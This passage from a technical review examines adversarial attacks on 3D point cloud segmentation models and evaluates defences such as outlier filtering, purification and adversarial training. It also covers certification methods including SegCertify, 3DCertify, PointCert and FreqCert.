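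CTA-seg is not a good attack for testing this, however, because it stops as soon as the IoU drops below the threshold. Its examples only just fool the original model, so they would probably transfer poorly to another model even if the two used similar features.

Xu and colleagues found stronger transfer with an attack designed to make every label wrong. Their unbounded attack perturbed 400 clouds to fool a pretrained PointNet++, which then scored 7.2% on them. A PointNet++ that they had trained themselves scored 34.4% on the same clouds. PointNet++ scored 39.0% on clouds perturbed to fool ResGCN-28, compared with 82.65% on clean data. Perturbations made for a different architecture were therefore only slightly less effective against PointNet++ than those made for another PointNet++. But these perturbations changed colour, so the results suggest that the models share weaknesses in how they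 use colour but do not show whether the same is true of shape.

The road-scan results for moved points are hard to interpret. At a budget of 9 cm, MinkUNet kept 25% of its clean mIoU on scans perturbed to fool PointNet, while PointNet kept at least 92% of its own on scans perturbed to fool other networks. If the networks depended on the same shapes, one might expect attacks on each to damage the other. Voxel networks may just be vulnerable to 9 cm of movement in almost any direction, and only a comparison with random movement of the same size could show whether the damage depended on the specific perturbations made for PointNet.

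Research on classifiers suggests that low transfer is partly due to how attacks are designed. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* restricts the perturbation to a small set of directions meant to capture what objects have in common, which makes it transfer better than an unrestricted perturbation. Pang and colleagues also improved transfer by targeting features that are critical to several networks. In *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the attacker finds critical points from the cloud alone, without access to the target model or its training data. This would hardly be possible if each classifier depended on a different set of points.

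These classifiers did not take colour as input, so any features they shared had to be geometric. Segmentation models that use colour can differ from each other in more ways. Pang and colleagues leave segmentation for future work. They expect to need an extra graph network to keep the attacked points spatially consistent, because segmentation depends heavily on local structure.

### Why might recolouring do more damage?

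Reliance on colour is a reasonable explanation for some models. Xu and colleagues observe that RandLA-Net and PointNet++ make extensive use of features such as colour to improve their accuracy. In the noise test on ScanNet described earlier, Point Transformer V3 failed to segment the scene when heavy noise corrupted its input features, apparently colours and surface normals, even though the positions were correct. This doesn't show that the model depends on colour alone, because normals describe shape and the model had never trained with such corrupted features.

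The strongest evidence that geometry still matters when a network has colour comes from Tao and colleagues. Their Minkowski network on ScanNet had only colours as point features. Moving the points by up to 1 cm cut mIoU from 72% to 11.5%, even though the colours were unchanged.

Even this result does not isolate the effect of shape. Each point keeps its colour when it moves, so a coordinate attack also rearranges the colours in space. On a 2 cm grid, it can blur the edge of a poster or move dark points into a previously bright cell. To separate the two effects, one could move the points and then give each one the colour of the clean-scan point nearest to its new position. If the attack then did much less damage, the rearranged colours would account for the difference.

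Blocked gradients could also make colour look more vulnerable than coordinates, because they weaken coordinate attacks much more than colour attacks. Both Xu and colleagues and CTA-seg use plain gradients. When Tao and colleagues tried plain gradients on the same ScanNet network, the attacks failed to cause most of the possible damage. Blocked gradients may also explain why CTA-seg needed large displacements to attack Point Transformer V3, which sorts its points on a grid.

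A network's resistance to small coordinate changes also depends on its training. A network trained on randomly jittered copies of each scan learns to give the same labels after small movements, but it could still depend entirely on larger shapes. Xu and colleagues attacked models that others had already trained, so they did not vary the training.

*PointACL* (2022) shows how much training can affect robustness. It pretrains DGCNN to produce similar features for different versions of the same scan, including adversarial ones, then tests segmentation on Area 6 of S3DIS under a 15-step gradient attack with an 8 cm budget. Accuracy under attack was about 25 percentage points higher than with the same kind of pretraining but no adversarial versions, and mIoU was about 14 points higher. The architecture and dataset were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The network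 may have changed what it relied on, for instance from fine surface detail to coarser shape, but the attack alone can't show whether it did.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

The most direct test of reliance on geometry is to train the same network with and without colour, then attack both versions by moving points within the same budget in centimetres. If colour protects a model when its geometry is wrong, the version without colour should lose much more accuracy. If both lose about the same, colour offers little protection. The test also needs scores on unperturbed point clouds, because a network that segments almost as well without colour could hardly have depended on it for most of its labels.

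None of the attacks described here includes this pair. Tao and colleagues come closest, since their indoor networks used colour and their road network used coordinates among its features. Under the lead-gradient attack at 1 cm, the road network kept a higher mIoU than the ScanNet network but a lower one than the S3DIS network. However, the networks, grid sizes, scenes and classes all differ, so this comparison can't show what colour contributed.

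Matching the budgets for colour and coordinates requires a way to convert between them. One option is to find the amount of random noise in each channel that lowers accuracy by, say, five percentage points, and give the attacker the same amounts. Another is to use each sensor's typical measurement error. These may give different answers, so it would be safer to plot accuracy against budget for both channels and check whether one does more damage at every plausible conversion rate. Existing results from Xu and colleagues and from CTA-seg don't allow this comparison, because Xu and colleagues' table counts points and CTA-seg searches for a single successful change.

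Both attacks would also need several random starts and smooth substitutes for the neighbour search and the grid. Attacking colour and coordinates together is a convenient way to check the optimiser. If the joint attack does less damage than attacking colour alone, as it did on ResGCN-28, the optimiser is too weak for a comparison of the two channels.

Small perturbations, such as a 1 cm attack, will still not reveal reliance on coarse geometry. A researcher could test for it by making large, visible edits to otherwise normal scans, such as lowering a table top to 10 cm above the floor or giving a chair the colours of the wall behind it. If the model labels the lowered table top "floor" but still labels the recoloured chair "chair", it depends on coarse shape and position.

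## Which defences restore accuracy when points have been moved?

Most defences for segmentation models either clean the scan before the model labels it or change how the model is trained. Papers on cleaning methods often report large recoveries, but mostly against attackers who don't know about the defence. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked scans, has the best evidence of working against moved points. But in the indoor test described below, a model trained this way still kept only about half of its usual mIoU under attack.

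Filtering deletes points before segmentation, either at random or because they lie unusually far from their neighbours. It can remove a point that an attacker has moved well away from a wall, but it can't repair one that has moved a centimetre and still lies close to its neighbours. Purification keeps the points and estimates where they were before the attack, for example by moving each one towards a surface fitted through its neighbours. Training-based defences leave the scan unchanged and train the model to give the same labels when points move.

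### Why is segmentation harder to defend than classification?

Many of these methods come from classification, which needs only one label for the whole point cloud, so a classifier can lose a tenth of a chair's points and still identify the chair. Segmentation needs a label for every point, including those a defence deletes. If deleted points count as errors, as in Mahima and colleagues' tests, accuracy cannot exceed 90% when a filter deletes 10% of a scan. Giving each deleted point the label of the nearest remaining point usually works better, but it can fail at the edge of an object, where that point may belong to something else.

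Purification also tends to distort edges and thin parts. If a purifier moved each point to the average position of all points within 5 cm, the border of a whiteboard mounted 2 cm in front of a wall would blend into the wall, and a chair leg 3 cm thick would shrink to roughly a line. A classifier could probably still recognise the chair, but a segmentation model might mislabel the leg. Attackers often move points by about the size of these details, so smoothing that removes a 2 cm perturbation tends to remove real details of that size as well.

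### Random sampling and outlier removal

Simple random sampling deletes a fixed number of randomly chosen points. Xu and colleagues deleted 50 of the 4,096 points in each cloud. Their bounded coordinate attack moved 2,994 points on average, and about 2,957 of those would remain after the deletion. The deletion mainly changes neighbour lists. If each point has 16 neighbours, about 18% of the lists lose and replace at least one member, which could disrupt a perturbation tuned to the exact lists. An attacker who expects this can average the gradient over many random deletions, as Athalye and colleagues did with randomised image classifiers.

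Statistical outlier removal uses a threshold. For each point i, let dᵢ be the average distance to its k nearest neighbours. Let μ be the mean of these values over the whole cloud and σ their standard deviation. The filter keeps the point only if

dᵢ < μ + α × σ.

Typical settings are k = 2 and α = 1.1. Suppose that on a scanned wall μ is 3 cm and σ is 1 cm, so the threshold is 4.1 cm. If a point's two nearest neighbours are each 3 cm away, an attacker can move it up to 2.8 cm straight off the wall without the filter deleting it. A 1 cm shift, which was enough for Tao and colleagues to ruin a network's segmentation of ScanNet, would easily pass the filter. Points that move together are even harder to catch, because the distances between them hardly change. If many points move far apart, μ and σ rise, which raises the threshold.

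The filter also deletes points from clean scans. If dᵢ were normally distributed, about 14% of their points would exceed the threshold. On road scans, these would mostly be distant points, so the filter would thin out faraway pedestrians and poles, which already have few points.

Xu and colleagues tested both filters with ResGCN-28 on 100 clouds from S3DIS. Their attacks altered colour but not coordinates, so the results are only indirect evidence about moved points.

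| Colour attack | Filter | L2 size of perturbation | Accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | None | 6.50 | 42.1 | 30.1 |
| | Random sampling | 6.57 | 46.1 | 36.2 |
| | Outlier removal | 6.56 | 46.9 | 36.9 |
| Unbounded | None | 4.30 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| | Random sampling | 6.22 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| | Outlier removal | 9.44 | 41.5 | 29.9 |

Outlier removal raised accuracy by 35 percentage points against the unbounded attack but by only 5 against the bounded one. Neither filter brought accuracy close to the model's 85.9% on clean data.

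The gain of 35 points probably wouldn't carry over to a coordinate attack. Xu and colleagues measured the distance between neighbours using colour as well as position, so a recoloured point could count as an outlier without having moved. A coordinate attack leaves colours unchanged, so the filter couldn't use colour changes to find the moved points. The perturbation in this test was also more than twice as large as in the test without a filter, and Xu and colleagues note that this made the changes easier to detect.

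The gains against the bounded attack are small, and chance may explain part of them. Accuracy on individual clouds under this attack ranged from 0% to almost 100%, so an average over 100 clouds is not very precise.

### What if the attacker knows about the filter?

Sun and colleagues tested this on DUP-Net, a defence for object classifiers. DUP-Net removes outliers with the rule above, uses a second network to fill in the surface with new points, and then classifies the result with PointNet. A Carlini-Wagner attack computed on PointNet alone reduced its accuracy to 0%. DUP-Net scored 84.5% on the same perturbed objects, close to its 86.3% on clean ones.

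They then attacked the whole of DUP-Net. The filter either keeps a point or deletes it, so its decision has no useful gradient. At each step, they found which points the filter would keep, treated that choice as fixed and computed the gradient through those points. DUP-Net's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 0%, but the attack needed larger changes, with an average L2 of 1.62 compared with 0.77 for the attack on PointNet alone.

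When each coordinate could move by at most 0.01 (an L∞ budget), PGD reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%. Movements this small produce few outliers for DUP-Net's filter to remove, and Sun and colleagues found that the network it uses to fill in the surface was also sensitive to these movements.

GvG-PointNet++, another defence for classifiers, uses a learned detector to predict the object's centre from each local feature, and ignores features whose predictions are too far off. Its accuracy was 25.2% under an attack on the classification loss alone, with an L2 budget of 0.08, and fell to 7.5% when Sun and colleagues added the detector's training loss to the attack. When they attacked only the detector, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, accuracy fell to zero because the defence discarded so many features that it could no longer recognise the object.

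A filter in front of a segmentation model might be open to the same kind of misuse. To hide a distant pedestrian, an attacker could spread the person's points slightly so that the filter deletes them. If the software then copies labels from the nearest remaining points, it may label the pedestrian as road without the attacker having to fool the segmentation model.

These results show why a defence needs an adaptive evaluation, a test against an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Xu and colleagues describe no such attack on either of their filters. Their accuracy figures are for attacks that don't account for the filters, and an attack that does could probably reduce accuracy further.

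### Purifying range images

Gkillas and colleagues developed a purifier called DU-AP for networks that segment LiDAR scans as range images. Given an attacked image Y, it looks for a clean image X that makes the following sum small:

½‖Y − X‖² + λ × R(X) + μ × ‖∇ₕX‖².

The term ‖Y − X‖² keeps the result close to the recorded image. R is a learned penalty on images that don't look like normal scans. ∇ₕX is the difference between neighbouring pixels, so the last term favours smooth surfaces. The weights λ and μ set the balance between the terms.

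DU-AP runs five rounds of two steps on each scan instead of solving this problem fully. One step adjusts the image to reduce the closeness and smoothness terms, and the other passes it through a small convolutional network that removes what looks like a perturbation. Training sets the weights in both steps. This technique, deep unrolling, turns a fixed number of rounds of an optimisation method into the layers of a network.

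The team attacked the segmentation network LENet with PGD and compared DU-AP with two other defences. ATOP is a purifier based on a generative network and adapted from work on photographs. Zhou and colleagues' method retrains a range-view network on attacked scans. The table gives mIoU as a percentage. For the test drive, the score measures agreement with LENet's predictions on the clean scans.

| Scans and score before attack | Budget | No defence | DU-AP | ATOP | Retraining |
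|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI, 64.7 | 3 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 58.7 | 56.4 |
| | 6 | 46.9 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 55.7 |
| | 9 | 41.7 | 57.5 | 56.1 | 53.1 |
| SemanticPOSS, 52.7 | 3 | 39.8 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| | 6 | 36.5 | 46.0 | 44.5 | 43.1 |
| | 9 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 43.2 |
| Test drive, 100 | 1 | 43.7 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 46.1 |
| | 2 | 36.1 | 43.7 | 41.2 | 38.4 |
| | 3 | 32.5 | 40.1 | 38.7 | 35.7 |

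DU-AP has the highest score in every row. It recovered 69% to 74% of the lost mIoU on SemanticKITTI and 57% to 59% on SemanticPOSS, slightly less than the 60% that the paper claims at every budget. On the test drive, where LENet ran on unfamiliar data, it recovered only 11% to 18%. The drive is the most realistic of the three tests, so the benchmark figures may be a poor guide to how well the purifier would work on a new vehicle.

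DU-AP is also weak on cars, which the averages don't show. On SemanticPOSS at a budget of 6, the attack lowered IoU for cars from 78.7% to 41.7%. DU-AP raised it to 54.7%, while retraining raised it to 67.1%. DU-AP did better for people, raising their IoU from 67.1% under attack to 74.3%, close to the clean 76.5%. The smoothness term might be partly responsible for the result on cars, since it penalises the sudden change in distance at a car's edge, but people have sharp edges too.

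Gkillas and colleagues describe the purifier as fast enough for real-time use on a car's computer, but they give no running time in milliseconds. They report that it has 0.05 million parameters, compared with 4 million for LENet and 5 million for ATOP. Parameter count is a rough guide to speed because a convolution reuses each parameter at every pixel. Running their five-layer denoiser five times on a 64 × 1,024 image would take tens of billions of multiplications per scan. A graphics processor may be fast enough to do this in real time, but that would need to be measured.

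They also don't report how LENet performs when DU-AP cleans an unattacked scan. Most of a car's scans will be unattacked, so even a small loss of accuracy on them could outweigh the benefit. The attack also changed range images directly, so the results don't show how well DU-AP would correct points moved in 3D, where the projection already weakens some attacks.

The attack in these tests was not adaptive to DU-AP, because it used LENet's gradients and did not account for the purifier. Every step of DU-AP is differentiable, so an attacker could run PGD through the purifier and LENet together, without the workaround that DUP-Net's filter required. The reported recovery could shrink considerably under such an attack.

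Purifiers built on diffusion models, which generate a clean cloud by removing noise in many small steps, are harder to attack this way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) tested purified classifiers with several adaptive attacks. Some targeted the internal features that guide the diffusion model, some estimated the gradient through the generation process, and others used only the outputs. A purifier for segmentation would need similar tests, with the loss summed over points.

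### Separating the classes during training

Chen and colleagues tried to make a model adapted from synthetic to real road scans more robust without training it on attacked scans. They found that attacks made the features of different classes overlap, so they added two components that keep those features apart.

One is an invertible network that converts features from synthetic scans to resemble those from real scans, and back, while a penalty discourages the model from assigning probability to wrong classes. The other is a memory bank that stores 64 representative features per class. Training pulls each new feature towards the stored features of its own class and away from those of other classes. If the classes are farther apart, an attacker should have to change a feature more to alter its label.

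They measure robustness with

robustness drop = (clean mIoU − attacked mIoU) / clean mIoU.

The original model had 41.12% mIoU on clean scans from SemanticPOSS. PGD reduced this to 31.93%, a relative drop of 22.35%. With both components, mIoU under PGD was 37.81%, a relative drop of 8.05% from the original model's clean score. The paper's headline improvement of 14.3% is the difference between these two drops, while mIoU under PGD rose by 5.9 percentage points. The drop would be 7.6% if measured from the improved model's own clean score of 40.91%.

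Under attack, the IoU for buildings rose from 42.75% to 65.75%, which accounted for almost a third of the gain in mIoU. The IoU for fences hardly improved, and the IoU for traffic cones fell slightly. The defence lowered mIoU on clean scans by 0.2 percentage points, a very small loss if the robustness is real.

The attack was probably too weak to establish that. With steps of 0.10, it left the undefended model with 78% of its clean mIoU. In Mahima and colleagues' tests, PGD with a 9 cm budget left another Minkowski-style network with 40%. The datasets and training differ, but Chen and colleagues also used plain gradients, which are unreliable on voxel networks. They don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations for the improved model. If they reused the original model's perturbations, the test was not adaptive.

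The second attack, iterated FGSM, adds little independent evidence. The improved model scored 37.74% mIoU under it, almost the same as under PGD, and the undefended model's scores for every class were also nearly identical under the two attacks. Under the published formulas, the two attacks should move points by quite different amounts, so they were probably more alike in practice.

The robustness drop is also easy to misread. A model that labelled every point "ground" would have a drop of zero, because no attack could change its output. Comparing drops makes sense only when the attacks are equally strong and the clean scores are considered too.

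Li and colleagues address a related problem, in which the attacker corrupts the synthetic training scans. Their defence gives rare classes more weight during pretraining. During adaptation, it uses confident reconstructions from an extra decoder to restore the shape of the scans. It is meant to produce a good model from corrupted training data, not to protect a trained model from points moved later.

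### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the model on the worst perturbations that an attack can find. It looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over training scans of [max over R in S of L(P + R, y; θ)],

where P is a scan, y its labels, L the loss and S the set of perturbations within the budget. For each batch of scans, an attack first searches for displacements R that raise the loss. The training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked scans. With seven PGD steps per batch, training takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

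*PointACL* also included this kind of training in its S3DIS tests, which had an 8 cm budget. The network, DGCNN, used only coordinates, so it could not rely on colour instead.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean mIoU (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | mIoU under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pretraining, no attacks | 82.37 | 55.54 | 13.85 | 5.60 |
| Adversarial training with labels | 80.29 | 52.99 | 55.61 | 28.53 |
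| PointACL pretraining | 78.69 | 49.85 | 39.08 | 19.12 |

Contrastive pretraining teaches a network to give similar features to different versions of the same scan. PointACL uses attacked versions and versions that keep only the points where the surface direction changes sharply. It then freezes the network and trains a small output network on labels. Ordinary adversarial training did better than PointACL both with and without an attack, so PointACL's main advantage is that its pretraining doesn't need labels.

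Adversarial training raised mIoU under attack from 5.6% to 28.5%. It appears to lower clean mIoU by about 2.6 percentage points, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the network without adversarial training had frozen features. A network trained fully on labels without attacks would probably have scored higher on clean scans, which would make the true drop larger.

The pretraining in these experiments also included random shifts of up to 5 cm per point. The version without attacks probably used them too. If so, they gave it little protection, since its mIoU still fell to a tenth of the clean value.

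Adversarial training adds no separate filter or purifier, so a white-box attack on the trained model already accounts for the defence. This makes the test fairer than those of the cleaning methods, but it may still overestimate robustness because plain gradients miss changes in DGCNN's neighbour lists. A longer attack on the indoor scans might also have done more damage, since the attack in *PointACL*'s tests on classifiers kept getting stronger up to about 25 steps.

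Some loss of clean mIoU is likely, because a model that gives the same labels however points move within 8 cm cannot use the 2 cm gap between a whiteboard and the wall. A smaller budget would preserve more of these details but protect against fewer attacks. *PointACL* found a similar trade-off in classification, where giving the attacked copies more weight raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on clean objects.

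How much a network gains from adversarial training also depends on its design. Sun and colleagues found that max-pooling limits what PointNet can learn from adversarial training on objects. They replaced it with a layer that sorts each feature's values over all the points and passes the sorted list through a small learned network. This raised accuracy under attack from 18.5% to 47.0% without lowering accuracy on clean objects. PointNet and PointNet++ also use max-pooling for segmentation, so the same replacement may help there, but Sun and colleagues tested only classifiers.

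For voxel networks, the quality of the attack used in adversarial training is likely to matter most. If the attack relies on plain gradients, the model may learn to resist only the weak perturbations it produces. Tao and colleagues' lead gradient produces stronger ones, but calculating it would add to the already heavy computation that adversarial training requires.

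## Can a segmentation be proved stable when points move?

A model that survives every attack its designers try may still fail against a better one, as DUP-Net did. A proof would rule out such failures for every perturbation within a stated limit. Researchers have produced such proofs for point cloud segmentation, but only for single objects, and only for very small movements or restricted ones such as rotations.

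Certified accuracy is the share of all points whose labels are both correct and provably stable. It gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under attack gives an upper bound. If certified accuracy is 35% and an attack reduces the model's accuracy to 60%, the worst-case accuracy for that perturbation budget lies between 35% and 60%. A point without a proof isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the proof method may be too crude to show that its label is stable.

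### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and takes a vote. It began with image classifiers, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) adapted it to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*.

Two simple adaptations fail. The first treats the labelling of the whole cloud as a single answer. If each of 1,024 points independently kept its usual label in 99% of the copies, only about one copy in 30,000 would reproduce the full labelling, so no labelling would get a majority. The second certifies each point separately and reports the smallest result, so one unstable point leaves the whole cloud without a guarantee.

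Fischer and colleagues' algorithm, SegCertify, leaves unstable points without a label:

1. Make 100 copies of the cloud and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Segment each copy and take each point's most common label as its candidate.
2. Segment 1,000 new noisy copies and count how often each point gets its candidate label. Counting on new copies avoids favouring labels that did well in the first 100 by luck.
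3. For each point, test whether the candidate's true probability under the noise is above a threshold τ, which is at least 0.5.
4. Make the tests stricter to allow for the number of points.
5. Return the candidate label for every point that passes, and abstain on the rest.

Step 4 matters because errors accumulate across points. If each test could wrongly pass a point 0.1% of the time, a cloud of 2,048 points could contain about two false guarantees on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of points, so the chance of even one false guarantee in the cloud is at most 0.1%. Fischer and colleagues mainly use the Holm correction, which applies that strict level to the strongest result and gradually relaxes it for the others, while keeping the same overall error rate.

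At moderate thresholds, the correction only slightly raises the share of votes a point needs. With τ = 0.75, a point needs about 79% of 1,000 votes to pass an uncorrected test and about 82% to pass the strictest corrected one. With τ = 0.99, even a unanimous vote fails the strictest test. A label with a true probability of exactly 99% would win all 1,000 votes about once in 23,000 tries, but that test allows an error only once in two million. Higher thresholds therefore need more copies.

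### The certified radius

Moving the points by a perturbation δ shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, a label with probability p falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where ‖δ‖₂ is the whole-cloud L2 size of the perturbation, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The label keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half. For every point that passes the threshold, that is true up to the certified radius

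R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.674, so R is 0.067. This limit applies to the whole cloud. An attacker could move one point by the full 0.067, but if 1,024 points all move equally far, each can move only 0.0021. The noise moves each point by 0.16 on average, about 75 times as far.

The proof treats the network as a black box, so abrupt changes in neighbour lists and voxel grids don't weaken the guarantee, although they hamper gradient attacks. This holds as long as the software recomputes the lists and grids for every noisy copy.

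The published theorem claims slightly more than its proof supports. It states that a point with a label keeps it everywhere within the radius, but the proof shows only that the label keeps more than half of the votes, which may be less than the threshold τ. With τ = 0.75, a label with 80% of the votes on the clean scan could fall to 57% under attack, and SegCertify would then abstain. An attacker may therefore be able to remove a certified label, but not replace it with another. A label would need more than 91% of the votes on the clean scan to stay above this threshold throughout the radius.

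### Results on object parts

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 ShapeNet-Part objects of 2,048 points each, scaled so that the farthest point was at distance 1 from the centre. They trained two versions of PointNet++ on noisy objects, one using only coordinates and the other also using surface normals, which give the direction a surface faces. The noise moved the points but left the normals unchanged. The table gives the results for σ = 0.25, with the radius calculated from the formula above.

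| τ | Noisy copies | R, whole cloud | R spread over 2,048 points | Coordinates only: certified accuracy (abstentions) | With normals: certified accuracy (abstentions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.0037 | 62% (32%) | 78% (16%) |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.0057 | 52% (44%) | 71% (25%) |
| 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.0091 | 41% (56%) | 62% (35%) |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.0129 | 20% (78%) | 39% (60%) |

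Networks without noise or voting reached 90% accuracy with coordinates alone and 91% with normals, so accuracy drops a lot even at the smallest radius. On a chair whose farthest point is 60 cm from its centre, an attacker limited to that radius could move one point 10 cm or every point 2 mm. Certification took about 54 seconds with 1,000 copies and more than eight minutes with 10,000.

The results with normals assume that the attacker can't change the normals. This is reasonable for ShapeNet, whose objects are computer-made models. In a real scan, software usually estimates normals from the positions of neighbouring points, so moving the points would also change the normals. The results for coordinates alone are therefore a better guide to what the method could guarantee on a scan.

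The guarantee also covers only changes made after each object is centred and scaled, because that is when Fischer and colleagues added the noise. If an attacker moves the farthest raw point 10% farther out, the scaling step shrinks the rest of the object by about 9%. Across 2,048 points, that shrinkage can easily exceed the certified radius, so an attacker who can edit the raw scan may be able to get around the certificate.

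### What is the correct label of a moved point?

SegCertify did better on street photographs than on object parts, relative to the networks it started from. Fischer and colleagues explain that noise can move a point onto a different part of the object, where it has a different meaning. Noise in a photograph changes a pixel's colour but not its position.

Suppose an attacker moves a point from a chair's leg up into the seat. "Leg" is still correct for the surface the laser hit, but "seat" better describes the new position. A network that uses only coordinates can't distinguish the moved point from a real seat point. Attack evaluations and certified accuracy both use the point's original label. Using that label is uncontroversial when a point in the middle of a wall moves 1 cm, but much less so near the edge of an object or after a large movement.

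Suppose a model labels points purely by position, and a point lies at a distance d from a flat border with another part. The point stays on its own side in a share Φ(d/σ) of the noisy copies, which is above τ only if d is greater than the certified radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ). SegCertify therefore has to abstain on every point within R of the border. This is correct, because an attacker could use the whole perturbation budget on one such point and push it across.

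With R = 10 cm, points on the chair within 10 cm of a join between parts cannot be certified, which probably accounts for many of the abstentions. Features that stay with a point when it moves can help identify where it came from. A seat mostly faces up and a leg mostly faces sideways, which may be why adding normals halved the abstentions at τ = 0.75.

A model could give a less specific label instead of abstaining. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) did this for images in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*. If a pixel's label switches between "car" and "truck" under noise, their method tries to certify "vehicle". They tested it only on photographs, but it could suit indoor scans, where a point near the edge of a door might still get a certified label such as "part of the wall". It would help less at a border between unrelated classes, such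 as a chair leg and the floor.

### Calculating bounds for a rotation

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, which calculates bounds on a network's output when an object rotates by any angle within a given range. The method uses neither noise nor voting, and its guarantee applies to the network itself and has no error probability.

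The calculation starts with the coordinates. When a point (x, y, z) turns by an angle θ about the vertical axis, its new first coordinate is

x cos θ − y sin θ.

For small angles, this is close to the straight line x − yθ. For a point at distance 1 from the axis and angles up to 5° either way, the two differ by less than 0.004, so the coordinate always lies in a thin band around the line.

3DCertify carries these bands through the network layer by layer, widening them wherever a nonlinear step makes the exact range too hard to describe. At the output, it checks whether the correct label has the highest score everywhere within the bands. If it does, no angle in the range can change that label. If it doesn't, either the network is vulnerable or the bands have become too wide for a proof.

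Max-pooling widens the bands most, because PointNet takes each maximum over all the points. Suppose one input lies between −1 and 0.25, and another, x, lies between 0 and 1. An earlier verifier would limit the maximum only to 1 or less. 3DCertify uses the tighter limit 0.25 + 0.75x, which still depends on x and so preserves more information for later layers. Computing such limits for thousands of inputs at once would take too long, so 3DCertify handles groups of up to ten and then combines the groups. It also splits a wide range of angles into smaller ranges and proves stability for each separately.

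Lorenz and colleagues tested this on a part segmentation version of PointNet with 64 points per object. Of the points that the network labelled correctly, 3DCertify certified 96.6% for rotations of up to ±5° about the vertical axis and 95.7% for up to ±10°. Using simple intervals instead of the bands certified only 44.1% and 32.2%, respectively. With 1,024 points per object, 3DCertify still certified 95.5% for ±5°.

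These percentages exclude points the network already got wrong. With those points included, certified accuracy on the 64-point objects is 85.7% for ±5° and 84.8% for ±10°, according to Chu, Li and Li (2022) in *TPC*. Lorenz and colleagues also removed PointNet's T-Nets, small subnetworks that realign the input, because verifiers of this type could not compute efficient bounds for them.

### Rotations and free displacements

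A 10° rotation can move the outer points of an object by 0.17, far more than the 0.0037 per point that SegCertify allows when all the points move. But the rotation guarantee covers a much smaller set of attacks, because a rotation can't move points individually. If an attacker turns a chair by 5° and also moves one point by a millimetre, the rotation guarantee no longer applies.

Lorenz and colleagues tested free displacements only on object classifiers, letting each coordinate change by up to 0.01. 3DCertify could not certify any objects for a normally trained PointNet. Adversarial training raised the certified share of correctly classified objects to 22.2% for objects with 64 points and 3.2% for those with 256. Training the network directly to keep its calculated bounds narrow raised these shares to 91.4% and 84.7%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from about 86% to 78%. The same training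 on objects with 2,048 points gave 77.4% accuracy and certified 94.9% of the correct classifications.

Smoothing needs a whole-cloud radius of 0.01 × √6,144, or 0.78, to guarantee labels when every coordinate of 2,048 points can change by up to 0.01. No setting in the table above reaches that radius, but Fischer and colleagues also tested σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.82 at τ = 0.95. At that setting, certified accuracy was 30% with coordinates alone and 53% with normals. A part segmentation network trained to have narrow bounds might do better, but Lorenz and colleagues certified part segmentation only for rotations.

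### Certificates since 2021

Chu and colleagues applied random transformations instead of random noise. To certify a segmentation against rotation about the vertical axis, they turned the object by many random angles and took a vote over the predictions. On part segmentation with 64 points, certified accuracy was 87.8% for ±5°, 86.1% for ±10° and 70.8% for any angle, at 99.9% confidence. The method also covers shearing and twisting.

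The smoothing proof for rotation relies on two successive turns being equivalent to one turn by the sum of the angles. Chu and colleagues point out that this holds when both turns are about the same axis but not when the axes differ. Fischer and colleagues had reported 69% certified accuracy for small rotations about three axes, using a formula that appears to need this property, so their figure may not be a valid guarantee. For rotations about any axis, Chu and colleagues certify a dense set of sample rotations against small displacements that cover the gaps between them. They report results for this method only on classification.

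Some newer methods split the cloud into pieces, classify each piece, and choose the label with the most votes. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses a hash function to assign each point to one of many small clouds according to its coordinates, and a classifier labels each small cloud. Moving a point changes at most two small clouds, the one it leaves and the one it joins. In the worst case, each changed vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, so a lead of 200 votes survives any movement of 50 points, however far they go. On ModelNet40, certified accuracy was 79% for 50 changed points.

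*PointCert* can't protect against an attack that moves every point slightly, because even a tiny change gives a point a new hash value and could change every small cloud. It would also be hard to adapt to segmentation, because each point appears in only one small cloud and so would not get multiple predictions to vote on.

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025; published at a 2026 conference) proposes FreqCert. The method links nearby points into a graph and breaks the shape into patterns, from smooth variation across the object to fine detail. It then groups points by the pattern in which each is strongest, samples 32 small, overlapping clouds from these groups, classifies each cloud and takes a vote. The paper reports certificates for object classification against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 0.12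 over the whole cloud, compared with 0.02 for a smoothing baseline.

The *FreqCert* proof has a serious gap. The argument is that a small perturbation leaves each point in the same groups, so each small cloud keeps its predicted label. But the points in a small cloud have still moved, and the classifier takes their coordinates as input, so its prediction can change. *PointCert* avoids this problem because its unaffected small clouds are exactly the same as before. The *FreqCert* proof also relies on the false inequality 2x + x² < x/2 for small positive x. The reported radii are therefore not reliable guarantees.

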